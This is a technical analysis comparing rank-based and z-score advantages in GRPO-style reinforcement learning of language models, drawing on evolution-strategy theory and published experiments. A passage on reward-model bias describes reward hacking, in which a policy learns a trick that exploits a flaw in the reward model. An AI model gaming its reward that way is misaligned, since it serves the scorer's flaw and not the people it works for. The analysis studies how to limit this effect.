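Standard reward ranking differs because comparison data partly determine the gaps between a reward model's scores. The Ranking Reward Model that Niu and colleagues built is a closer parallel. It reads several answers together and outputs only their order, so the policy update has no magnitudes to discard. But its training data come partly from a conventional reward model, whose scores determine the order of equally correct answers.

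With such a judge, the designer still has to choose the spacing of the ranks, which together with β determines how far the policy moves from the reference. Every prompt also gets the same spread of advantages, because a ranking doesn't show whether the best answer is slightly or vastly better than the worst.

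## Does robustness to outliers carry over?

Only a small part of the outlier argument carries over to GRPO. When an evolution strategy weights candidates by raw fitness, one extreme value can dominate the update, but GRPO's z-scores already prevent most of that. Ranking also keeps the other answers in a group from getting nearly equal weights when one score is extreme. Neither method helps if the extreme score is wrong, because the answer that received it still ranks first.

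### One bad value in an evolution strategy

The search gradient does not limit how much one candidate's fitness can affect the update. The earlier example had eight candidates, a mean of 0 and a step size of 1. The table shows the update to the mean under four kinds of weights if a simulator fault returns 1,000 instead of −20.25 for the worst candidate, the one at −1.5. The rows use different scales, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

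| Weights | Update without the fault | Update with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Raw fitness | 4.9 | −186 |
| Z-scores | 0.94 | −0.58 |
| NES utilities | 1.13 | −0.14 |
| Centred ranks | 0.31 | 0.09 |

With raw fitness, the faulty candidate reverses the update's direction and makes it 38 times as long. With centred ranks, the update is shorter but keeps its original direction, because the faulty candidate's weight cannot exceed the top weight of 0.5. With the NES utilities, the update points slightly the wrong way because they give the top rank more weight. Ranking therefore limits an outlier's influence only as much as the designer limits the top rank's weight.

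A fault can also ruin the step size, σ. The search gradient for σ multiplies each fitness value by ((z − m)² − σ²)/σ³, which is negative for candidates less than one σ from the mean. If the fault hits the candidate at −0.1, that candidate's term alone is about −124. At a learning rate of 0.005, the step size falls from 1 to 0.38 in one iteration, and the search closes in on a region far from the optimum. At 0.01, the step size becomes negative, which a standard deviation cannot be. Sun and colleagues want fitness shaping to prevent these two failures, premature convergence and numerical instability.

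Ollivier and colleagues raise the same objection to expected fitness in general, citing a 1989 paper by Whitley. They describe the rank weights in earlier algorithms as a heuristic for stability. In their own framework, the selection scheme caps the weights from the start.

### A group of eight with one extreme score

Suppose a reward model gives eight answers to one prompt the scores 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 20. The mean is 3.64 and the standard deviation is 6.19, so the top answer gets a z-score of 2.64 and the other seven fall between −0.43 and −0.33. GRPO then discourages the second-best answer about three quarters as strongly as the worst, while GOPO gives the second-best answer +1.43 and the worst −2.

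In the next table, only the highest of the eight scores changes. The rank advantages of the best, second-best and worst answers are 2, 1.43 and −2 in every row.

| Highest score | Z-score of the best | Z-score of the second-best | Z-score of the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.53 | 1.09 | −1.53 |
| 3 | 2.51 | 0.15 | −0.86 |
| 20 | 2.64 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| 200 | 2.65 | −0.37 | −0.38 |

The second-best answer's z-score turns negative once the highest score passes 3.7. Raising the highest score from 20 to 200, however, hardly changes the top z-score, because z-scores have an upper limit. In a group of G answers they sum to 0 and their squares sum to G. If one answer has a z-score of z, the others must sum to −z, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each of them equals −z/(G − 1). Therefore

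$$z^2 + (G-1)\left(\frac{z}{G-1}\right)^2 \le G \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |z| \le \sqrt{G-1}$$

For eight answers the z-score limit is 2.65, and an answer reaches it only if the other seven tie. (The limit is 2.47 in programs that divide by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation.) GOPO's limit of 2 is only about a quarter lower than 2.65. The gap widens in larger groups. For 64 answers the z-score limit is 7.9, while the limit on the rank advantage is still 2. This is consistent with Choi and colleagues' remark that standardised rewards are sensitive to outliers especially when each prompt has many answers.

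Standardising also confines the damage from an outlier to its own prompt. If an algorithm only subtracts the group mean, as some versions of GRPO do, the squared advantages in the group with the score of 20 add up to 306, compared with 0.42 in a group whose highest score is 1.7. In a batch of 128 prompts, that one group would outweigh the other 127 combined. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this classical outlier problem, because the squared advantages then add up to 8 in every group.

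An evolution strategy normally has no such protection, because its whole population forms a single group. In the simulator example, z-scores kept the update at a normal length but still turned it in the wrong direction. Outliers are therefore a stronger reason to use ranks in evolution strategies than in language-model training, even when both would otherwise use z-scores.

### What ranking adds

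Ranking helps language models by preserving the differences among the other seven answers. In the group where one answer scores 20, the other seven have z-scores that differ by at most 0.10, so the update moves the policy toward the top answer and away from the rest almost equally. Differences among the seven account for about 0.1% of the sum of squared z-scores, but under GOPO they account for 67% of the sum of squared rank advantages, however extreme the eighth score is.

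Niu and colleagues base part of their case on this effect, arguing that one overconfident score shifts the group mean, so the advantages of the normal answers collapse toward zero or take the wrong sign. The collapse loses information, but the sign is less of a problem than it looks because the group mean is only a baseline. If the score of 20 is accurate, the answer that scored 1.6 is worse than the group's average.

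Niu and colleagues also prove that rewards between 0 and 1, such as their ranks, have a variance of at most 0.25. But ranks protect against outliers because they are evenly spaced, not because of this bound. Z-scores have bounded variance too, since theirs is always exactly 1, and standard GRPO would standardise the rank rewards again, stretching them to a range from −1.53 to 1.53 in a group of eight.

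The benefit of this protection depends on how often extreme scores occur. If 1% of answers receive an extreme score, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one, which is roughly ten groups in a batch of 128 groups. In the remaining groups, z-scores separate the answers as usual. Neither Niu and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues measure how often a single score dominates its group, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

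The outlier argument supports at least one other method as much as it supports ranking. A designer could subtract the group's median, divide by the median distance from it, and clip the result to ±2. In the example, the median is 1.35 and the median distance is 0.2, so the seven ordinary answers get between −1.75 and 1.25, and the top answer gets 2. Like ranking, this method limits the outlier and separates the other answers, but it also preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so nearly tied answers still get similar scores.

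### When the extreme score is a mistake

Suppose the answer that scored 20 is actually the worst of the eight and should have scored 0.5. GOPO gives it +2 instead of −2, and the update makes it more likely. The other seven each drop one place, which lowers each one's GOPO advantage by 0.57. The best of them falls from 2 to 1.43, compared with a fall from 1.23 to −0.33 under GRPO. Ranking thus limits the harm to the correctly scored answers but still gives the wrongly scored one the largest advantage in the group.

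Errors that inflate a score move an answer up the ranking, and a larger group is more likely to have such an answer in first place. If the reward model wrongly gives 1% of answers a very high score, one of these answers ranks first in about 8% of groups of eight and 47% of groups of 64.

These mistakes tend to cancel out over many updates if they affect unrelated answers at random, but they can do lasting harm if they always favour the same feature, because they then push the policy in the same direction each time. Research on evolution strategies has dealt mainly with random error.

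### Noise that swaps ranks

Noise in fitness values can make a worse candidate score higher than a better one, and ranking does not correct this error because it preserves the order of the noisy values. Suppose two candidates' true fitness differs by 0.1 and each evaluation adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single evaluation of each puts them in the wrong order 41% of the time. Averaging ten evaluations of each reduces this to 23%, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1%.

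In *A Method for Handling Uncertainty in Evolutionary Optimization* (2009), Hansen and colleagues proposed uncertainty-handling CMA-ES (UH-CMA-ES), which measures this noise during the search and responds to it. The algorithm evaluates some randomly chosen candidates a second time. *CMA-ES with Adaptive Reevaluation for Multiplicative Noise* (2024) describes how it then ranks the old and new values together and computes an uncertainty level from the result. If the candidates' ranks change a lot, the algorithm can average more evaluations for each candidate, as *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise* (2024) explains. Because the test uses only ranks, it works for any noise distribution, and it needs few extra evaluations.

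Another response is to search more widely. *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) counts rank changes in the same way, but when the uncertainty passes a threshold, its algorithm increases the population's variance to spread the candidates further apart. The paper also observes that CMA-ES does some averaging without repeated evaluations, because it samples many similar candidates around one mean and combines them.

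Evaluating each candidate repeatedly leaves fewer updates within a fixed budget. With 10,000 evaluations and ten candidates per iteration, a strategy gets 1,000 updates if it evaluates each candidate once, but only 100 if it evaluates each one ten times. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, argue that the added accuracy is often not worth the lost updates. The candidates near the selection threshold usually have almost equal fitness, so ranking them correctly takes the most evaluations.

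Wang and Lu instead give each candidate its expected weight over all the rankings that the noise could have produced:

$$w_i^{*} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,w(\mathrm{rank}_i) \mid x_1, \dots, x_\lambda\,]$$

If a strategy keeps the best half, a candidate with a 60% chance of belonging to that half gets 60% of the full weight. For a given set of candidates, the average update to the mean is the same as with ordinary ranks, but the update no longer depends on one noisy ranking. To estimate the expected weights, the algorithm evaluates every candidate once and a few of them again. It stores the observed noise from many iterations, then repeatedly adds random draws from that store to the fitness values and ranks the candidates, without calling the function again.

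Wang and Lu's method, which smooths the weights, gave consistent gains in tests on noisy benchmark functions, policy search and hyperparameter tuning when the budget was tight and noise often changed the ranking. Smoothing can weaken selection when rankings are already reliable, so they added a check that switches back to standard CMA-ES.

### Why re-scoring reveals nothing

All of these re-evaluation methods need a second evaluation that can differ from the first. Wang and Lu mostly assume that repeated calls at the same point return independent samples whose errors average zero. But a reward model is normally a fixed network, so it gives the same prompt and answer the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. If UH-CMA-ES scored a group of answers twice, it would find no rank changes and treat the order as perfectly reliable. Averaging repeated scores would not correct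 a mistaken 20 either, because every repeat would also be 20.

Reward models still make many ordering errors. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested judges of translations between Chinese and English on texts with idioms, slang and specialist terms. Each test paired an expert's translation with whichever of four machine translations an automatic metric scored highest. A reward model they trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranked the expert's translation first in only 59% of pairs, and it would have made the same mistakes if it had scored the same translations again.

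Asking a judge to compare outputs instead of scoring them separately can expose such errors. When the language model DeepSeek-R1 scored each translation separately, it put the expert's translation first in 47% of pairs. Yang and colleagues attribute this weakness partly to the model giving identical top scores to translations of different quality. When it was given both translations together, it put the expert's first in 82% of pairs. Some judges also sample their reasoning at random, so their scores for the same output can vary. Averaging repeated scores removes only the error that varies between samples.

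Wang and Lu's expected weights could be adapted to a reward model without re-scoring, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns score gaps into probabilities that one answer beats another. An answer's expected rank would be 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each other answer beats it. In the example with the 20, the top answer would still get an advantage of 2, but the other seven advantages would lie between −0.58 and 0.01 instead of −2 and 1.43. This variant caps the outlier without exaggerating near-ties. However, it relies on the score gaps being calibrated, an assumption that ranking is meant to avoid. It also treats disagreement between readers as error in the reward model.

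Training averages over some errors of a deterministic reward model, much as CMA-ES averages over similar candidates. The policy keeps generating new answers, and if the reward model's errors vary unpredictably from one answer to the next, they behave like noise across the batch.

An experiment by Niu and colleagues is weak evidence that training can tolerate such noise. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, ranking correct answers above incorrect ones but ordering equally correct answers at random. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks was 37.5%, compared with 36.3% for GRPO and 38.0% for a trained ranking model. The random order did no visible harm, but their method limits how far an update can penalise a correct answer. If this run kept that limit, the noise could have done little damage.

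### A preference for the wrong feature

A reward model's systematic preference doesn't average out. Suppose half of a policy's answers use bullet points, which make them no better, but the reward model adds 0.5 to their scores. Without this bonus, the scores would be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In a large group, bullet points then raise an answer's average advantage by about 0.48 standard deviations of the advantages, whether the advantages are z-scores or based on ranks. Ranking gives practically no protection here because no individual score is extreme.

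Niu and colleagues encountered this kind of preference for long answers and corrected it by reordering the answers with information from outside the reward model, rather than relying on ranking. They sorted the correct answers by length into bins 2,048 tokens wide, placed the bins of shorter answers first, and used the reward model's order only within each bin. Without this correction, answers in one experiment grew from an average of 6,013 to 6,317 tokens, while accuracy stayed about the same (47.1% and 47.2%).

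An outlier can also be the first sign of a systematic error. Yang and colleagues warn that reward models that output only a score are prone to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to exploit a flaw in the reward model instead of writing better answers. Suppose one answer in a group of eight uses a trick that earns a score of 20. GRPO puts its advantage 3.02 above the average of the other seven, and GOPO puts it 2.29 above, so ranking may slow the spread of the trick at first. By the time half the answers use it, the average gap between answers with and without the trick has fallen to about 2 under GRPO but is still 2.29 under GOPO. Both methods keep reinforcing the trick, so stopping it takes a KL penalty or a reward model without the flaw.

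## Do stable step sizes carry over?

Ranking adds almost nothing to step-size stability, because GRPO's z-scores already make update size independent of the scale of the scores. Evolution strategies also need a separate mechanism to shorten steps near an optimum, and language-model training has only partial substitutes for it. The rank advantages used in GOPO make its updates larger than GRPO's.

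### What fixed weights stabilise

In the earlier example with eight candidates, cubing the fitness values made the raw search gradient about 400 times as long but left the ranked update unchanged. The ranked update is a weighted sum of the candidates' displacements, which scale with σ, so its length depends on σ rather than the fitness values.

One drawback is that rank-based weights don't shrink near the optimum. On f(x) = −(x − 3)², the expected gradient of the raw fitness falls from 6 when the mean is 0 to 0.2 when the mean is 2.9, so a search using raw fitness slows down as it approaches the optimum. With rank-based weights and a fixed σ, the search stalls where the sideways scatter of each step cancels its progress. For eight candidates with the default CMA-ES weights in 100 dimensions, Arnold's formula for the sphere puts this point about 18σ from the optimum, so getting ten times closer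 requires a σ ten times smaller.

### Path-length control

CMA-ES adjusts σ by looking at whether recent steps agree. Hansen keeps a fading sum of the steps that the mean has taken, called the evolution path:

$$p \leftarrow (1 - c_\sigma)\, p + \sqrt{c_\sigma (2 - c_\sigma)\, \mu_{\text{eff}}}\;\; C^{-1/2}\, \frac{m_{\text{new}} - m}{\sigma}$$

The constant c_σ sets how fast old steps fade. The matrix C^(−1/2) undoes the stretching of the sampling cloud, so steps in all directions count equally. The square root makes the path a standard normal vector if the ranking is random. In n dimensions, such a vector has an expected length L of about √n, and the algorithm compares the actual path with it:

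$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma \, \exp\!\left( \frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma} \left( \frac{\|p\|}{L} - 1 \right) \right)$$

Here d_σ is a damping constant near 1. σ rises when the path is longer than L, because successive steps then point in similar directions and fewer, longer steps could cover the same distance. σ falls when the path is shorter than L, because the steps then cancel each other out, which happens when the mean keeps jumping back and forth across the optimum. If the steps are roughly at right angles to each other, σ stays about the same.

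With five parameters and eight candidates, Hansen's default settings give c_σ = 0.365 and d_σ = 1.365. If steps of the length expected under random ranking all point the same way, the path grows to 2.1 times its expected length, and σ rises by 35% per iteration. If each step reverses the last, the path shrinks to 0.47 times its expected length, and σ falls by 13% per iteration. These changes compound, so ten iterations of reversing steps cut σ to about a quarter of its initial value.

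Ranking helps this mechanism because the weights, and therefore μ_eff, are known before the search starts. With raw fitness as weights, the length of a random step would depend on the fitness values, and the algorithm would have no fixed length to compare the path with. But ranking doesn't itself change σ. Hansen uses a separate rule for that, partly because the covariance matrix adapts too slowly to keep up with the best step length. On the sphere function, that length shrinks by a factor of about 1.28 for every n evaluations.

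Hansen notes that path-length control fails to find nearly optimal step sizes on very noisy functions. When noise makes the order of the candidates random, the expected change in the logarithm of σ is zero, so the rule doesn't shorten the steps even though they have become useless.

Natural evolution strategies have a comparable option for the learning rate. At each iteration, the method of Wierstra and colleagues reweights the existing candidates and uses a rank-based statistical test to check whether a learning rate 1.5 times as large would have produced better ones. If the test favours the larger rate, the method raises the rate by 10%, up to a maximum of 1. Otherwise it moves the rate a tenth of the way back to its initial value. On a test function with a long curved valley, the rate rose as the search entered the valley, fell while it followed the bend, and rose again near the optimum.

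### Why language-model training has a gap

If a policy's eight answers to a prompt score between 0 and 7 early in training and between 6.93 and 7 later, GOPO gives them the same advantages both times, from +2 to −2. An evolution strategy also keeps its weights constant as the candidates converge in fitness, but by then its step size σ has fallen, so the same weights produce a much smaller move. A language model has no σ, so its update is just the gradient times the learning rate, and neither depends on how much the answers still differ in quality.

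The closest counterpart to σ is the variety in the policy's answers. In the earlier example with two answers, let p be the probability of the better one. The expected gradient of the reward term with respect to the log-odds of that answer is 2p(1 − p), which falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.02 at p = 0.99. The update therefore shrinks as the policy becomes certain, but not when the policy still gives varied answers that have become equally good. Open-ended tasks such as chat have many equally good answers.

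### Partial substitutes

A learning-rate schedule can shorten the steps, but it does so at times set in advance. Choi and colleagues use a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with ten warm-up steps, during which the rate rises to its full value. A designer can also lower the rate toward the end of a run, but the reduction applies equally to prompts where the policy has stopped improving and to prompts where it still has much to learn.

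Language models are usually trained with Adam, the optimiser that Salimans and colleagues used, or a close variant. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A constant factor in all gradients cancels out, so Adam makes ranking even less necessary for controlling the overall size of updates. Adam also responds to agreement between steps, somewhat as path-length control does. With the usual averaging constant of 0.9, a parameter whose gradients always agree moves by the full learning rate, while one whose gradients have random signs typically moves by 23% of it. That figure stays at 23% however long the gradients remain random, whereas path-length control keeps shrinking σ as long as steps keep cancelling.

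Clipping ignores a token once its probability has moved far enough, but Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) point out in *OR ELSE* that this puts no hard limit on the length of the optimiser's step, the KL divergence or the policy's cumulative drift. Tokens share network weights, so updates for other tokens can keep changing the probability of a clipped one. Clipping also has no effect on the first update after sampling, because no probability has changed yet, so it never acts if the algorithm makes only one update per batch.

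Rane and colleagues replaced clipping with a loss that fades out smoothly as a token approaches a set margin. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with two answers per prompt and three random seeds. The policy still drifted far from the one that had generated the answers, and the new loss did not consistently reduce the drift. With either clipping or the new loss, the policy drifted substantially more than it did with methods that estimate advantages using a separate value network, but those methods also differed in other ways, such as response length.

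The KL penalty limits how far the policy can drift from the reference policy, but not how far it moves in one step. If all answers to a prompt are equally good and their ranking is random, the reward term has no consistent direction, and the penalty gradually pulls the policy back toward the reference, which prevents unlimited drift. But the penalty doesn't shrink the random part of each update, so the policy keeps fluctuating.

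None of these mechanisms measures whether the answers to a prompt still differ in quality. They can keep training stable overall, but they don't reproduce the gradual refinement that an adaptive σ gives an evolution strategy.

### GOPO's larger advantages

The mean square of G evenly spaced numbers that average zero is the squared gap times (G² − 1)/12, and GOPO's gap is 4/(G − 1). Choi and colleagues compare the result with the mean square of z-scores:

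$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \big(A_i^{\text{rank}}\big)^2 = \frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}, \qquad \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \big(A_i^{\text{z}}\big)^2 = 1$$

For eight answers, the mean square of the rank advantages is 1.71, so a typical rank advantage is √1.71 ≈ 1.31 times as large as a typical z-score. The last column of the table gives the KL weight that would restore GRPO's balance between reward and penalty.

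| Group size G | Mean squared rank advantage | Typical size relative to z-scores | Equivalent KL weight in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.50β |
| 4 | 2.22 | 1.49 | 0.67β |
| 8 | 1.71 | 1.31 | 0.76β |
| 16 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 0.81β |
| 64 | 1.38 | 1.17 | 0.85β |
| Very large | 1.33 | 1.15 | 0.87β |

GOPO lowers the relative weight of the KL penalty because it enlarges the reward term but not the penalty. Multiplying all advantages by 1.31 changes the gradient in the same way as dividing β by 1.31 and multiplying the learning rate by 1.31. Adam cancels the change in learning rate but not the change in β. A GOPO run with β = 0.04 therefore resembles a GRPO run with β of about 0.03, apart from the effect of ranking itself.

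Choi and colleagues' first theorem concerns the random part of the gradient. Let X_i be the direction in which answer i pushes the weights, before multiplication by its advantage. Let ξ be the difference between the gradient and its expected value once the advantages are known. If the random parts of the X_i are uncorrelated and each has an expected squared length of s², then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\xi\|^2 = \frac{1}{G}\; \mathbb{E}\left[ s^2 \cdot \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 \right]$$

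If s² is the same for both methods, this expression is 1.71 times as large under GOPO as under GRPO when G is 8. Choi and colleagues conclude that GOPO's gradients have larger norms, which they link to a steeper rise in KL divergence and faster convergence. They also say that ranking makes training more stable, which is hard to reconcile with a theorem that shows more gradient noise.

The increase comes from placing the endpoints at +2 and −2, not from ranking itself. For groups of eight, endpoints of +1.53 and −1.53 would keep the same order and even spacing but give a mean square of 1. The link to KL divergence also assumes a plain gradient step, whose length is proportional to the gradient. If the runs used Adam, larger advantages would not lengthen the steps, but the penalty would be weaker relative to the advantages, which could still let the policy drift faster.

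This complicates any comparison of the two methods at the same β and learning rate, including the one behind GOPO's reported win rates. The simplest control would be to multiply the rank advantages by 0.76. Another would be to multiply GRPO's z-scores by 1.31.

### The claimed bound for large groups

Choi and colleagues' other theorem bounds the norm of the reward gradient as the group size G grows. They assume that no X_i is longer than some constant C. Under GOPO, no advantage exceeds 2 in absolute value, so the norm is at most 2C. For GRPO, they assume that the z-scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and derive a bound that grows in proportion to √(log G). They infer that GOPO's updates are robust in large groups, while the gradient norm under GRPO tends to grow with G.

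That contrast does not follow. The proof replaces every advantage in a group with the largest one, and the largest of many z-scores does tend to grow with the size of the group. But the gradient averages over all the answers, and most of them have much smaller advantages. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that the average size of a set of numbers is at most the square root of their mean square, which for z-scores is always 1. Therefore

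$$\left\| \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i X_i \right\| \;\le\; \frac{C}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |A_i| \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2} \;=\; C$$

This derivation is this report's own, not Choi and colleagues'. It holds for every group size and any distribution of scores, and it still holds after averaging over prompts. A single z-score can be as large as √(G − 1), but only if the other answers' z-scores are so small that the average stays below 1.

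The same method gives a tighter bound for GOPO. For an even number of answers G, the average size of a rank advantage is G/(G − 1), so the bound on the gradient norm is 1.14C in groups of eight and approaches C as groups get larger. The bound for z-scores is therefore no higher than the bound for ranks at any even group size. Choi and colleagues' growing bound for GRPO is valid but loose, so it is not evidence that the norm grows.

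### Near-ties

Z-scores and ranks both turn small score differences into full-size advantages, as the earlier comparison of a narrow and a wide prompt showed. Subtracting only the group mean keeps the advantages small when the score differences are small.

Magnifying small differences helps an evolution strategy on an exact function. Near the optimum, all candidates have almost the same fitness, and the strategy can keep improving only because it still gives the best candidates much more weight than the rest. With a reward model, a small difference between scores may be mostly error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes each score as a true value plus noise. Dividing by the standard deviation helps when the true differences are large relative to the noise, and hurts when the scores are noisy and close together. In the paper's experiments,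 removing the division improved results with dense, noisy rewards and made little difference on math problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

Suppose the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1 for one prompt and 0.05 for another. True quality then accounts for 92% of the variance in scores on the first prompt and under 3% on the second. With z-scores or ranks, both prompts contribute the same total of squared advantages. With centred scores, the second prompt, whose answers are nearly tied, contributes about 8% as much as the first.

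*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for z-scores, a lower bound on the expected squared error of a prompt's gradient estimate. The bound is proportional to the noise variance divided by the reward variance, so if the reward variance falls to a tenth and the noise stays the same, the bound rises tenfold. The proof doesn't cover ranks, but ranking doesn't obviously avoid the problem, since it also keeps the mean square of the advantages constant.

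Removing the division can also cause problems. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Over five runs, standard GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time on average. Without the division, this fell to 0%, and average accuracy fell slightly, from 30.2% to 29.3%. The paper's own method, which normalises each reward separately, reached 81% correct formatting and 32.8% accuracy. These results are a warning for tasks that combine several rewards, but weaker evidence about training with a single reward model.

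A compromise is to set a minimum for the standard deviation. Rane and colleagues divide by the group's standard deviation or a small constant δ, whichever is larger, to avoid dividing by zero. A larger δ would also make nearly tied groups count for less. With δ = 0.1, a group with a standard deviation of 0.01 would get advantages a tenth of the usual size. A designer could shrink rank advantages by the same factor. That would restore the missing slowdown as answers converge, but the method would lose its invariance to monotone transformations, because δ is set on the reward model's scale.

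### Exact ties and binary rewards

GOPO's formula assigns each answer a different rank, and Choi and colleagues give no rule for ties. If a program orders eight tied answers arbitrarily, they receive advantages from +2 to −2, and the whole update is noise. Hansen says that an evolution strategy can respond to equal fitness values by increasing σ, but that the user should normally stop and reconsider the objective function.

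Averaging the advantages of tied answers, as Ollivier and colleagues do with weights, solves the problem. With binary rewards, if k of G answers are correct, each correct answer gets a rank advantage of 2(G − k)/(G − 1) and each incorrect answer gets −2k/(G − 1). These are the centred rewards multiplied by 2G/(G − 1), so ranking with averaged ties gives the same update, up to a constant factor, as GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Removing this division is the main idea in Dr. GRPO, which also changes how the algorithm accounts for the length of an answer.

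The table shows the advantages in a group of eight.

| Correct answers | Z-score: correct / incorrect | Averaged ranks: correct / incorrect | Mean square of averaged ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — / 0 | — / 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 2.00 / −0.29 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 1.71 / −0.57 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 1.14 / −1.14 | 1.31 |
| 7 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 0.29 / −2.00 | 0.57 |

The mean square of the z-scores is 1 in every group that contains both correct and incorrect answers, but the mean square of the averaged ranks shrinks as the group approaches agreement. If ties were broken arbitrarily, the mean square of the ranks would be 1.71 in every row, including the one with no correct answers.

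*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the difference to the standard deviation of a binary group, √(k(G − k))/G. This standard deviation is largest when half the answers are correct, so dividing by it gives relatively more weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives that, for large groups, GRPO maximises (2/π) arcsin √p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. An improvement of one percentage point then counts about five times as much at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5. With averaged ranks, it counts the same at every p, because the update follows the gradient of p itself.

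### Groups of two

With two answers per prompt, GRPO's z-scores are +1 and −1 whenever the scores differ by any amount, so GRPO is already a ranking method in this case. GOPO only doubles its advantages.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also observes that dividing by the standard deviation in a group of two keeps only the sign of the reward difference. It compares GRPO with and without the division on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of opinion-survey questions. With two answers per prompt, the results were indistinguishable (0.508 and 0.491), so discarding the size of the reward difference had no clear effect. This result may not hold for an ordinary reward model, because the rewards in this study depend partly on the other answers in the group.

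The experiment by Rane and colleagues also used groups of two. Their replacement for clipping uses only the sign of each advantage, which in such small groups discards nothing that GRPO would have kept. Both versions gave every pair of answers a full-size update, even when the reward model scored the two almost equally. This may have contributed to the large drift they observed, but they did not test larger groups or unnormalised scores.

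## Does ranking reward-model scores improve language models in experiments?

Ranking reward-model scores probably improves language models a little. When one study gave GRPO the same reward-model scores as raw values and as ranks, the ranks did better by 0.8 to 1.6 points on a writing benchmark. GOPO won most of its comparisons with GRPO, but its policies also drifted from the reference policy faster, and nobody seems to have compared the two at equal drift. The larger gains in other studies come mostly from better judges rather than from ranking an existing judge's scores.

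### GOPO against GRPO

Choi and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation (the TL;DR dataset), chat (UltraChat) and instruction following. They used Skywork as the reward model, except in the smallest model's chat runs, which used QRM. Every run used 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt.

For summarisation and chat, GPT-5 compared one answer from each method, shown in random order. It picked a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the method that won most of them won the comparison. GOPO's win rate is the share of prompts on which it won. Choi and colleagues measured this rate with both methods at the same training step, using three sampling temperatures (a higher temperature makes the answers more varied). The table summarises the published win rates,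 one for each combination of step and temperature.

| Model and task | Lowest | Highest | Average | Below 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, summarisation | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0 of 30 |
| 1.7B, chat | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 8 of 30 |
| 4B, summarisation | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 5 of 30 |
| 4B, chat | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 4 of 30 |
| 8B, summarisation | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0 of 24 |
| 8B, chat | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 5 of 24 |

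GOPO lost 22 of 168 comparisons, most of them on chat. Choi and colleagues' own tables contradict their claim that wherever training stops, GOPO's policy is "guaranteed to either tie or win". At a temperature of 0.5, the 8B chat model lost at steps 50 and 150, with win rates of 0.46 and 0.47. The 4B summarisation model's average win rate fell from 0.57 over the first three tenths of training to 0.50 over the last three tenths. GOPO did better overall at the final checkpoints, where it won 16 of 18 comparisons, tied one and lost one, with an average win rate of 0.54.

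Choi and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by generating answers with several random seeds, so the intervals don't cover the variation between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning.

Instruction-following results are published only for the 1.7B model. A program checks whether each answer obeys explicit constraints, such as a ban on commas, so the scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. GOPO's best checkpoint scored higher than GRPO's at every temperature and came earlier in training. But each best checkpoint was chosen from many by its score on this same benchmark, which inflates both methods' results, and the paper shows the scores only in a plot.

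GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward sooner. On summarisation it took about half the steps (100 of 200 for the 8B model and 250 of 500 for the 1.7B model), and on chat the 8B model took 125 of 200. This reward comes from the same reward model that trained the policy, so it measures how quickly each method raises that model's scores.

### What equal steps leave open

If ranking only moved the policy faster along the path GRPO would have taken anyway, GOPO would win at equal steps for as long as more training helped. It would also reach GRPO's final reward early, and its policy at that point would be as good as GRPO's final policy. The published results fit this account fairly well. When GOPO had just matched GRPO's best reward, the judge scored it between 0.50 and 0.53 against the final GRPO policy, so the two were nearly indistinguishable.

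With eight answers, GOPO's advantages are typically 1.31 times as large as GRPO's, which is a reason to expect the two methods to learn at different speeds. The larger advantages also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. Choi and colleagues report that GOPO's KL divergence rises steeply, but the paper includes no run with the two methods' advantages rescaled to the same size.

Size alone may not explain GOPO's speed on summarisation, where it matched GRPO's final reward in about half the steps. A policy that simply moved 1.31 times as fast would have needed 76% of them. However, a weaker penalty also raises the level at which the reward flattens out, and a curve rising towards a higher level can pass the lower one early. The paper's data can't separate this effect from a real benefit of ranking.

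The rule for stopping the runs doesn't make GOPO and GRPO comparable. Choi and colleagues set a KL "drift budget" to compare models of different sizes. The budget is the KL divergence that the 1.7B model reached after 500 steps, and they stopped the larger models once GOPO had reached it. If GRPO drifts more slowly, its run ends at the same step with a lower KL divergence.

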